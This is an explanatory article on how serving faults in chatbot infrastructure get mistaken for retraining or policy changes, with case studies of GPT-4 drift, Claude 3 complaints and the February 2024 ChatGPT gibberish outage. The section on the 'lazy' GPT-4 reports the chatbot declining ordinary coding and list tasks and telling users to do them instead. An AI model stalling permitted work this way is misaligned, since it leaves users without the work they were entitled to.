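# Inference infrastructure bugs mistaken for changes in chatbot behavior or policy

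## How a chatbot's answer is produced and where it can change

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers written requests with text from a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. Training produces a long list of numbers, the model's weights, which stay the same until the company that offers the chatbot (its provider) replaces the model. Running the finished model to answer requests is called serving or inference, and it needs a large body of separate software and hardware. An unintended error in this software or hardware, called a serving fault, can make a chatbot write differently or produce nonsense even though its weights have not changed.

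Users see only the chatbot's answers, so when the answers get worse, many conclude that the provider has retrained the model, tightened its rules or cut costs. They are sometimes right, but in several well-documented cases since 2024 the cause was a fault in the infrastructure that runs the model.

Suppose someone asks in English how to descale a kettle, and a Thai word appears in the middle of an otherwise sensible reply. Several causes could produce the same result on the screen. Training may have left the model with a tendency to mix languages, a chip may have miscalculated, or the app may have included an old Thai conversation in the request. The word may also be a rare accident of the random way chatbots pick their words.

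Models sometimes mix languages even on healthy servers. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave leading commercial models translation tasks with answers in non-Latin scripts and counted the answers that contained stray characters. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat put misplaced Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of its answers, and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family did so in 2.27%. These rates do not apply to the kettle example. Zhang and colleagues consider it so rare for a less common language to intrude into text in a dominant one that their filter never blocks such intrusions. A Thai word in English prose is therefore weak evidence that the model is not the cause.

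Serving software also produces strange characters. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five widely used programs for running language models. Of these bugs, 102 made the program return text it should not have, and 37 of those filled the text with garbled characters. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, traced Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in some of Claude's English answers in 2025 to a serving fault.

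### The path of a request

A request first passes through the product layer, everything the provider builds around the model. The app adds a system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that comes before the user's message. It also attaches the earlier conversation, may run filters, and chooses settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Pan and Li (2025) note in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* that some chatbots insert a large number of hidden tokens that the user didn't write. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model quite different text.

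Routing software then decides which server, and sometimes which model, will handle the request. It often picks the least busy server. Servers may use different kinds of chips. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the company explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that each platform needs its own optimizations. A fault on one platform can make answers worse for some users without affecting others.

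The server then splits the text into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character that the model handles as one unit, and each token is represented by a number. Liu and colleagues found 12 bugs in which the software split text into the wrong tokens, so the model received something other than what the user had typed.

The chip then turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes these rows through a series of layers, where it multiplies them by the weights. Pan and Li stress that the weights are the same for every request. The output is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Qwen3 produces 151,936 scores, 27,658 of them for Chinese and Japanese tokens, whatever language the user is writing in. A model with Thai tokens in its vocabulary likewise scores each of them at every step of an English answer, though such scores are normally very low.

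Doing these multiplications fast enough for millions of users takes a good deal of engineering, and a handful of terms from it will come up again and again:

- A kernel, as TU Berlin's *CUDA Programming Model (Conceptual)* defines it, is a function that runs on a GPU. One kernel might multiply two tables of numbers.
- A compiler translates the model's code into a form that runs quickly on a particular kind of chip. OpenXLA, a project of several large technology companies, maintains one called XLA.
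- Numerical precision is the number of digits the chip keeps for each number. It always drops some, and the small rounding errors can add up from layer to layer. Quantization means storing the model's numbers with fewer digits still, which makes the model cheaper to run at some risk to accuracy.
- Batching means processing several users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers up, and so the rounding, which is why identical prompts can get different answers, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.
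- A cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so that the server need not work them out afresh for every new token. Requests that begin alike, for example with the same system prompt, can share one.

The server converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to them, a step called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one until the answer is complete. A single bad token therefore becomes part of the text that the model uses to produce the rest of the answer.

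Finally, the software turns the tokens back into text, which the app displays. Liu and colleagues describe a bug in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, in which characters appeared correctly on the command line but not when the same program ran as a server. In such a case, the model produces the right tokens and the error occurs in the last step.

### From scores to a word

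A small example shows how little it takes to produce the Thai word. Suppose the answer so far is "Pour the vinegar into the" and there are only three possible next tokens: "kettle" with a score of 5, "tank" with a score of 3 and a Thai word with a score of 0. The server turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. The three powers are 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 169.5.

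| Token | Score | Probability | Score with fault | Probability with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 5 | 88% | 5 | 26% |
| tank | 3 | 12% | 3 | 3.5% |
| Thai word | 0 | 0.6% | 6 | 71% |

The right-hand columns show what happens if a faulty kernel returns 6 for the Thai word instead of 0. The word goes from very unlikely to the most likely continuation. The weights, the system prompt and the rules about what the chatbot may say have not changed. If engineers compared the model file with a backup copy, they would find the two identical.

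Even without a fault, if a stray token had a 0.6% chance at every step, an answer of 300 tokens would contain at least one about 83% of the time. Providers therefore often restrict the choice. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, so with *k* set to 2 the Thai word in the healthy example drops out. This does not protect against the fault, however. Once the Thai word has a score of 6, top-k keeps it and removes "tank". The top-k step can also go wrong by itself. If it dropped "kettle" by mistake and kept the other two, the answer would say "tank" 95% of the time, although every score was correct.

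Another setting, temperature, makes all unlikely tokens more or less likely. The server divides every score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the healthy scores become 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and the Thai word's chance rises to nearly 6%. A provider might deliberately choose such a setting to get livelier prose.

Some providers return the logarithm of each token's probability (its logprob) along with the answer. In the example, the Thai word's logprob is about −5.1 on a healthy server and −0.35 on the faulty one. An outsider who can see the logprobs of the leading candidates could spot the fault even when the random choice was "kettle" and the text alone would not reveal it.

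A serving fault can also produce wrong answers that read normally. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows two answers from Google's open model Gemma 3 to the same arithmetic problem about a sandwich order. The model gave the correct total of $29 when run on reference software. When run on vLLM, a widely used serving program that had a bug at the time, it added up the food wrongly and answered $100, just as neatly and confidently. The bug cut the model's score on a standard test by nearly 30%. No error message appeared, and developers spent months looking in the wrong places. A user who saw the wrong answer would most likely conclude that the model had become less intelligent.

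### Four places where behavior can change

A chatbot's behavior can change in its weights, in the serving, in the product layer or in the provider's written rules for the model.

The weights change when the provider trains the model further or replaces it. In one harmless example, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins frequently. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality using a reward that was meant for good answers but also favored creature metaphors. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and the model then in use mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports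 that mentions rose again with the next model, GPT-5.5, which had never offered the personality, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. The habit was by then in the weights, so removing the personality from the product could not remove it.

Serving covers everything from routing to the conversion of tokens back into text, and its faults are spread across several parts of the system. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved bugs in two popular serving programs, all of which had lowered the quality of answers without raising an error. About 31% of the causes lay in the program's general code, 26% in its implementation of the particular model, 25% in kernels and 19% in numerical precision alone. The causes of Anthropic's problems in 2025 were similarly varied. InfoQ (2025) lists a routing error, a misconfiguration that disturbed the generation of tokens, and a compiler bug.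 Some changes in serving are decisions rather than faults, such as quantizing a model to save money, even if the answers get worse as a result.

A change in the product layer can be as small as one sentence in the system prompt, and its effects can look very much like those of a change in the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its programming assistant, says the company used training, prompting and product design to make a wordy model briefer. A user who notices shorter answers cannot tell from the answers which of the three was responsible.

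Providers write down how their models should behave, what they should refuse and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Editing such a document doesn't change a chatbot's answers until the provider trains the model on the new text or puts it into a system prompt or a filter. A real change of policy therefore also changes the weights or the product layer. Users most often go wrong by assuming that a change in answers means the policy has changed. A chatbot that suddenly refuses a harmless request may be following a new rule, but a clumsy filter or a side effect of training can cause the same refusal when the rules are unchanged.

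### Whether, where and on purpose

People who complain about chatbots tend to conflate three questions: whether the behavior changed, if so in which of the four places, and whether the provider intended the change.

The usual word for a worsened model, "nerfed", shows how easily this happens. It comes from video games, where it describes a weapon or character that the developers have weakened. Applied to a chatbot, it generally means that the provider has secretly made the model worse, usually to save money. People who use it this way assume both that something changed and that the change was deliberate, often because of a few bad answers. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a critical round-up of complaints on Reddit, includes users who found the Chinese model DeepSeek "nerfed" through some providers. If only some providers were affected, a difference in serving or in the product layer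 is a more likely explanation than a weakened model.

Grush (2026), a technology journalist, makes a more careful complaint in *I used to love Claude*. Over a few weeks, he found that Claude was mistaking innocent questions for sinister ones and misreading what he wanted more often. He blamed the latest models but admitted that he was not sure what was going on. New weights or a revised system prompt could explain both observations. They might also have separate causes, with a stricter filter causing the suspicion and something else causing the misreadings, or Grush might have been asking harder questions during those weeks.

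Testers can in principle measure whether behavior changed. The standard tool is an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks that they can give to the model before and after the supposed change. They need many answers from both before and after because sampling is random. The tasks also have to resemble the ones on which users noticed the trouble. Anthropic had difficulty even with its own product. It writes that early reports about Claude Code were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

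Intention is harder to establish, partly because a company can make a change on purpose without intending all its effects. In the same post, Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades its models and that it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to shorten long delays. These statements are consistent if the company wanted faster answers and misjudged the effect on quality. But a user whose answers got worse can still correctly say that the change was deliberate. The goblins are a clearer example of an unintended effect, because OpenAI designed the reward but nobody wanted the goblins.

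Outsiders learn about a company's intentions mostly from its postmortem, a published account of what caused an incident and how its engineers fixed it. Postmortems are often detailed and sometimes embarrassing to the company, which makes them more credible, but the company still has an interest in how the incident is understood. Outside evaluations can confirm that answers got worse, but not what anyone at the company intended.

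## Complaints that GPT-4 and Claude 3 had got worse, 2023–2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the summer many AI enthusiasts were convinced that it had got worse. The newsletter article *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* recalls that there were already rumors in early 2023 that OpenAI was throttling ChatGPT to save money, which OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick denied in May. After an alleged leak of GPT-4's design, a claim that OpenAI had weakened the model to cut computing costs spread widely. OpenAI denied this too. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) reports that the people who were sure of the decline took the denial as gaslighting.

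The software developer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws. But he also complained that OpenAI published no release notes, which left users with no record to check rumors against and developers building on a model that changed "in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months".

### GPT-4 in March and in June

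In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley, seemed to confirm that GPT-4 had got worse. The researchers had put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In one widely reported test, they asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, as VentureBeat's *Not just in your head ChatGPT's behavior is changing say AI researchers* reported. GPT-3.5 improved by 79.4 percentage points on the same questions, but this got much less attention.

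The researchers later revised the paper and added tasks. These are the revised results for GPT-4:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Giving an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
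| Answering questions that take several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Visual puzzles | 24.6% | 27.2% |

Most of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The researchers checked this on the opinion survey, where GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, its answers differed on only 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) singles out this check because such studies rarely measure how much a model appears to change when it hasn't.

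But the two versions were separate models, which OpenAI offered to developers under separate names. The study shows that OpenAI had replaced the weights behind the name "GPT-4" and that the new model behaved very differently. It does not show that either version changed after its release, and it gives no evidence about OpenAI's motive. Zaharia confirmed that the team was not accusing OpenAI of making the model worse on purpose. Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

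### Did GPT-4 lose an ability or a habit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought that the public had misread the paper and that some of its tests were poor. They distinguished a model's capabilities from its behavior. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which a company does once per model. Its behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, a much cheaper second stage that companies repeat often. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress an ability, so a model may stop doing something it could still do if asked differently.

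The first version of the prime-number test used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not give the answer away. GPT-4's March version classified nearly all of them as prime, and its June version classified nearly all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. None of the four versions could really do the task, and GPT-4's apparent loss of mathematical skill was a change in its default guess. The models often listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without trying them.

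The revised paper includes composite numbers, and the March version still scores higher, 84% to 51%, but this result is also consistent with a change in the model's default guess. The June version's 51% is about what random guessing would score. The added composites included easy ones such as 16,450 and 9,175, which the March version recognized as divisible by 2 or 5, and a model that answers "prime" unless it finds an obvious factor does well on such a mixture.

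The change is clearer in the happy-number test. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 27% and the June version 32%. The instruction raised the March score by 56.6 points but the June score by only 3.2, because the June version did not follow it and gave only a number. The average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters in March to 10 in June.

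The code test had a similar flaw. The researchers sent each answer to an automatic judge, which rejected anything that was not pure code. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks used for display in a chat window, so the judge rejected those answers. Once the researchers stripped the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming.

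Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is little comfort to a frustrated user. A company whose software feeds code written by GPT-4 directly into another program has a broken product either way. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also does not prove that GPT-4 lost no capability, since it shows only that the paper offers no evidence of a loss.

### The "lazy" GPT-4

In November 2023, users complained that GPT-4 would no longer do the work they gave it. When Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked for a list of calendar dates, it suggested he use another tool, according to Semafor's *Has ChatGPT really gotten lazy*. When he asked for about 50 lines of code, it gave him a few examples to use as a template. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tested it and thought the complaints might be true, CIO Dive reported. The system could still do the tasks but prompted users to do them instead.

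According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot*, some users thought OpenAI was weakening the chatbot to prevent misuse, which would make the laziness a matter of policy. Others suspected the company was trying to save money. OpenAI had just paused new subscriptions because it was short of capacity, and shorter answers are cheaper to produce. Semafor found no evidence of a deliberate strategy.

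OpenAI's explanations are not very consistent. On November 29, Owen Campbell-Moore, a product manager at OpenAI, answered one complaint with "This is a bug, we're working on it!", as MySmartPrice reported. On December 8, the official ChatGPT account wrote that OpenAI had not updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", in a post reproduced in Dataconomy's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT got lazier* (2023). One user asked how a model could get lazy if it was just a file. OpenAI replied, in a post quoted by Analytics Drift, that the model had not changed itself. It added that only some prompts might be affected, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice.

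On that account, the laziness arrived with a new model and people noticed it weeks later. OpenAI added that training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal behavior. Its remedy was also a new model, which fits that account. On January 25, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce "laziness" in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). In early February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy", as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*. OpenAI never said what it had fixed. The users were probably right that something had changed, but nobody has shown that OpenAI intended it.

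### A winter break

Another popular theory was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested it by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task under two system prompts, one with a date in May and one with a date in December. He collected 477 answers for each. The May answers had an average length of 4,298 and the December answers 4,086, about 5% shorter, according to figures that Willison (2023) reproduced. By Lynch's statistical test, chance alone would produce such a gap about once in four million attempts.

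Ian Arawjo, another researcher, objected that the test assumes a normal distribution, which the answer lengths did not follow. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023) reported that he repeated the experiment and found no significant difference. With 477 answers on each side, the non-normal distribution is not a very serious problem, but the failure to reproduce the result is. Zaharia told CIO Dive that the effect was small and could well be due to chance.

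Even if Lynch was right, the date explains little about the complaints, which were already common in November. An answer that is 5% shorter is also very different from a refusal to write code. The idea behind the test is still sound, because a system prompt that contains the current date gives the model a different input every day, which can change its answers even if its weights stay the same.

### Anthropic's frozen file

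Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and within weeks its users were also complaining that it had got worse. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied in April, in a comment that Willison (2024) preserved. He wrote that the model was a static file that never changed, and that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded it from "a frozen pristine copy" and ran exactly the same software. He said that Anthropic had not changed the temperature either, and that "we don't see anywhere where drift could happen."

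If this was accurate, Anthropic had not retrained Claude 3, replaced it with a cheaper model or made its word choice more random, which were the changes that people who talked about nerfing most often suspected.

The comment omits the product layer. A new system prompt, a stricter filter or a different way of shortening long conversations could change the answers without changing the file. The computation can also go wrong when the file is intact. Two months earlier, ChatGPT had written nonsense because kernels gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, as OpenAI explained in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). Engineers intend to run "identical servers", but the three serving bugs of August and September 2025 made Claude's answers worse without any change to its weights.

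Clinton also argued from the design of the system and cited no measurement. Anthropic could have run the same evaluation at launch and again in April, which would have caught a decline even if no one could identify the cause.

### Seeing a decline that is not there

Suppose that nothing had changed at all. Some users would still have had good reason to think otherwise, simply through bad luck.

Chance alone can make an unchanged model seem to get worse. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks and the outcomes are independent, about 3.3% of users who try ten tasks will see it fail at least half the time. Among a million users, that is about 33,000 people, enough to produce many forum complaints. If each of the million tried two sets of ten tasks, about 12,000 would see at least nine successes in the first set and at most five in the second, and to them the model would seem to have become much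 worse.

The same arithmetic shows why complaints are a poor guide to serving faults. If a fault cuts the success rate to 60% for one user in twenty, the number of people with at least five failures rises from about 33,000 to about 49,500, and nearly two-thirds of them are still using unaffected servers. These figures assume that each task succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one person's tasks resemble each other, so bad runs are more common.

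People also give a chatbot harder work as they come to trust it. If it succeeds at 95% of letters and 60% of programs, a user who goes from asking for programs 10% of the time to 50% will see the success rate fall from 91.5% to 77.5%. Users also remember a brilliant answer from the first week more easily than the mediocre ones around it, which makes the decline seem worse. Few people save their old prompts and try them again.

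Complaints collected in bulk do not show their causes. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of negative reviews of a chatbot app, found that users often judged new versions by comparing them with earlier ones. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzed 668,063 Reddit posts. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the share for Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. But the models, the users and their tasks all changed in those years, and the posters knew which company they were judging.

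In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) held the model constant. (This is a different Chen from the one who tested GPT-4 in 2023.) They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. They kept only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, the period of the complaints about GPT-4 and Claude 3.

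For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Voters could still tell good answers from bad, since in 2024 they preferred the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Individual voters became harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was almost the same in May 2023 and August 2024, even though the models had improved. A model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

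Harder prompts could explain part of the rise. The data contain no prompt texts, only labels such as language and difficulty. Accounting for these labels lowered the rise only to 1.57 points, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. A serving fault is an unlikely explanation because 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models showed the same trend, and they came from competing companies. The data don't show whether voters expected more or had become better at spotting mistakes, and visitors to such a site are not typical users.

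Chen and colleagues also corrected for the rising standard by estimating the monthly change from pairs that did not include a given model and subtracting it from that model's results. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A provider that keeps an old, unchanged model in its user tests could make the same correction, which would make a decline confined to one model easier to detect.

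## The ChatGPT gibberish outage of February 2024

On the afternoon of February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Users and researchers had argued for months over whether GPT-4 had got worse. This time the change was obvious, and OpenAI published an explanation about a day later.

OpenAI recorded the incident on its status page. These are the entries in Pacific time:

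| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| February 20, 3:40 p.m. | OpenAI is investigating reports of "unexpected responses" |
| February 20, 3:47 p.m. | It has identified the problem and is working on a fix |
| February 20, 4:59 p.m. | It is still monitoring the situation |
| February 20, 11:14 p.m. | ChatGPT is operating normally |
| February 21, 5:02 p.m. | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

The time of the all-clear is probably wrong. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* put it at 11:14 a.m. Eastern (8:14 a.m. Pacific) on Wednesday, February 21. A news agency story in Inquirer Technology, *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024), likewise reported that more than 16 hours passed before the all-clear. The fault itself may have ended earlier, because a 404 Media journalist got normal answers from ChatGPT on Wednesday morning while the "monitoring" notice was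 still up.

### What the answers looked like

Many answers sounded like English prose but made no sense. 404 Media reproduced one containing the words "The 12th to the degree and the pool to the land". Digital Trends described another that looked like a real reply until one read it closely, because it used jargon and proper sentence structure.

Some answers contained words that don't exist. A user discussing the Jackson family of musicians received "Schwittendly, the sparkle of tourmar on the crest", according to The Verge's *ChatGPT spat out gibberish for many users overnight before OpenAI fixed it*. ChatGPT also switched to Spanish with people who had written only in English. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes an apology that includes the question "Or submarine-else que quesieras que dove in-toe?" The word "quesieras" is a misspelling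 of *quisieras*, which means "you would like".

Other answers got stuck repeating a phrase. After recommending a jazz album, ChatGPT repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. Jeffrey's *Forget hallucinations, ChatGPT has developed full blown dementia* describes more than a page of "It is – and it is", with a single "It is – and it always is".

The gibberish often started partway through an answer. For example, a user in *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had asked GPT-4 whether sheer curtains could go over blackout curtains. The answer opens with two paragraphs of sensible advice. The third contains the phrase "window topography", and the grammar starts to break down soon afterwards. Near the end, the answer contains sentences such as "A shop stop for trite wares, there are!" When the user asked where the answer had gone wrong, ChatGPT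 produced more nonsense, but it also quoted "bespoke part of your room decor" from the earlier answer as the turning point, which is a plausible guess.

### Guesses at the cause

The most popular guess was that OpenAI had set the temperature too high. This was sensible, since a high temperature also makes unlikely words more likely. *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024) and Popular Science both reported the guess, though Popular Science could not verify it. Bathgate's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* quotes a Reddit user who had found the model "almost completely unstable" at temperatures above 1.5. Others suspected a test of a new version of GPT-4 or ChatGPT's recently introduced memory feature.

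In Fast Company's *ChatGPT is behaving weirdly (and you’re probably reading too much into it)*, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said she thought OpenAI had updated some component and set off a cascade of effects. She suspected a filter or one of several models rumored to work together inside ChatGPT. OpenAI had made an update, but apparently to a different component.

Some people doubted that there was a fault. Jeffrey found users on X who suspected a hoax, or who accused others of provoking the nonsense with prompts left out of their screenshots. The Verge also warned that such images were easy to fake. That was a reasonable worry about any single screenshot until OpenAI acknowledged the problem. VentureBeat (2024) reported that on Wednesday morning the official ChatGPT account wrote that it "went a little off the rails yesterday".

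### OpenAI's explanation

In a seven-sentence explanation, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "an optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug on February 20. OpenAI had therefore changed something on purpose, but the nonsense was an accident. OpenAI did not name the optimization. The error turned up in the kernels, which suggests that the aim may have been to make answers arrive faster.

The numbers that stand for tokens are only labels, not the model's weights.

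OpenAI says the bug was "in the step where the model chooses these numbers". It compares the error to a bad translation, because the model chose "slightly wrong numbers" that produced meaningless text.

The phrase "slightly wrong numbers" puzzled some readers. The person who started the discussion *can someone explain to me what went wrong with chatgpt* wondered whether the model had produced the right numbers and the software had then looked up the wrong words, so that "I love ice" came out as "Is there lake". Someone replied that the bug might instead have worked like a higher temperature setting, making the text more random but still close to sensible.

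More likely, the kernels returned slightly wrong scores and the random choice then fell on unsuitable tokens too often, though OpenAI does not spell this out. Neighboring token numbers usually belong to unrelated words, so a number that was literally a little off would give a word unrelated to the subject. The curtain answer stays with rooms, light and decor long after its grammar breaks down. If the software had only looked up the wrong words at the end, the model would have continued from correct tokens and the answer would not have got steadily worse.

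OpenAI explained that "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations." Kernels are the functions that do the arithmetic on the chip, so they can return wrong results even when the model's weights are intact. A "configuration" might mean a type of chip, the number of chips that share the work or a version of their software. If only some machines had the affected configuration, that would explain why some people got nonsense while others had no trouble. Bathgate reported that the problem seemed to be confined to GPT-4, which may have run on different configurations from OpenAI's smaller models.

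In the last sentence, OpenAI states that it found the cause, released a fix and confirmed that the incident was over.

OpenAI did not disclose how many users the bug affected, which kernel caused it, when the nonsense began and ended, or why its tests had missed the bug. It has given more detail about other incidents. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024), about an outage that June, gives the start and end to the minute and reports that most requests failed at one point. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) names a misconfigured internal experiment as the root cause. But those outages produced failed requests and blank replies, which are easy to count. A server that returns nonsense on time is working normally by the usual measures, so OpenAI may not have known how many people received nonsense.

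Willie Agnew, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Fast Company that it was worrying if small updates could visibly break the model and still pass OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI's explanation suggests one way this could have happened. ChatGPT would have passed if engineers tested the update only on GPU configurations where the kernels worked. In that case, the tests may have been good but needed to be repeated on every kind of machine that would run the model.

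### How one wrong token leads to another

OpenAI did not explain why the nonsense was half fluent, so the following account is an inference from how language models work.

A small error in the scores rarely makes an absurd token the most likely choice. Most tokens score too low for a slight change to matter, so the error usually favors tokens that nearly fit. "Window topography" is wrong, but it still puts an English noun where a noun belongs. Because many tokens are only parts of words, a bad choice can also produce a word that doesn't exist. ChatGPT wrote "assistantance" in an example from the *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense* thread. The model seems to have picked "assistant" instead of "assistance" and then added the missing ending.

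Random characters would require much larger errors, which would leave the scores mostly unrelated to the text so far. Some serving bugs do produce garbled characters, but others produce text more like ChatGPT's during the outage. Of the 102 bugs with wrong output that Liu and colleagues examined, 20 produced meaningless text and 13 produced endless repetition, in one case of the letter "e".

Even a low error rate per token matters because an answer contains many tokens. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. (OpenAI has not published an error rate, so this figure is only an illustration.) The chance that the first 50 tokens are all correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so most answers would begin correctly. The chance that 300 tokens are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of at least one wrong token.

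But at that rate, a 300-token answer would contain only three wrong tokens on average, too few to turn advice about curtains into gibberish. The rest of the damage comes from feedback. Each wrong token becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and models tend to continue a text in its existing style, so one odd phrase makes another more likely.

Suppose each wrong token adds one percentage point to the chance of an error at every later step. The expected number of wrong tokens after *n* steps is then 1.01ⁿ − 1, which is about 19 for 300 tokens instead of 3. Fewer than two of them fall in the first hundred tokens, between four and five in the second hundred, and more than twelve in the third. The curtain answer got worse in roughly this way.

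Researchers have disagreed about how much errors accumulate. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reported that a small language model still produced text of reasonable quality when given shuffled or even random words to continue. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) tested whether the total error grows faster than the length of the text, as it should if errors cause more errors, and concluded that errors do accumulate.

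In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied hardware errors by flipping single bits in three small open models as they answered questions from 13 standard tests. Average accuracy on a test fell by at most about five percentage points. Later layers often corrected the error, and a single miscalculation that did not change the current token usually had no further effect. A flipped bit in the stored weights did more harm on longer answers because it remained for every later token. Without a fault, the models solved 42.4% of the problems on one programming test, compared with 40.2% after a single early miscalculation and 38.2% when the error persisted from that point.

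A bad kernel is more like the persistent error, since it can go wrong at every token. A model can often recover from one bad word, but on an affected machine it would keep producing more bad words. Huang and colleagues also noticed that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the other main language in its training text. The Spanish in ChatGPT's output may have had a similar cause.

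### Why people recognized the fault, and what they read into it

The nonsense appeared suddenly, affected many people asking about unrelated things, and disappeared after a fix. A provider might want shorter answers or more refusals for policy or cost reasons, but neither would be a reason to produce nonsense words such as "tourmar". GPT-4's "laziness" three months earlier was much harder to judge because the answers still made sense and the problem lasted for weeks. Griffin and Popular Science mentioned the two episodes together, but the episodes probably had different causes. OpenAI released a new model to address the laziness, while its fix for the gibberish took hours.

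Some mistakes that night were less obvious. A reader commented under Jeffrey's article that ChatGPT had said February had 32 days and then "corrected" itself with another wrong answer. The same fault may have caused this, but chatbots also made such mistakes when their servers were working properly. The subtler token errors in Claude in 2025 were also hard to tell apart from ordinary mistakes.

Even though the malfunction was obvious, people looked for meaning in the output. Fast Company reported that one user hoped ChatGPT was not "in too much distress". Others joked, or half joked, that it was becoming sentient. Griffin describes a user who asked for help with code and got a long, rambling answer containing the phrase "Let's keep the line as if AI in the room". The user, reading it at two in the morning, found it scary. That much near-English is bound to contain a few phrases that sound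 meaningful, and people are more likely to share those than the rest.

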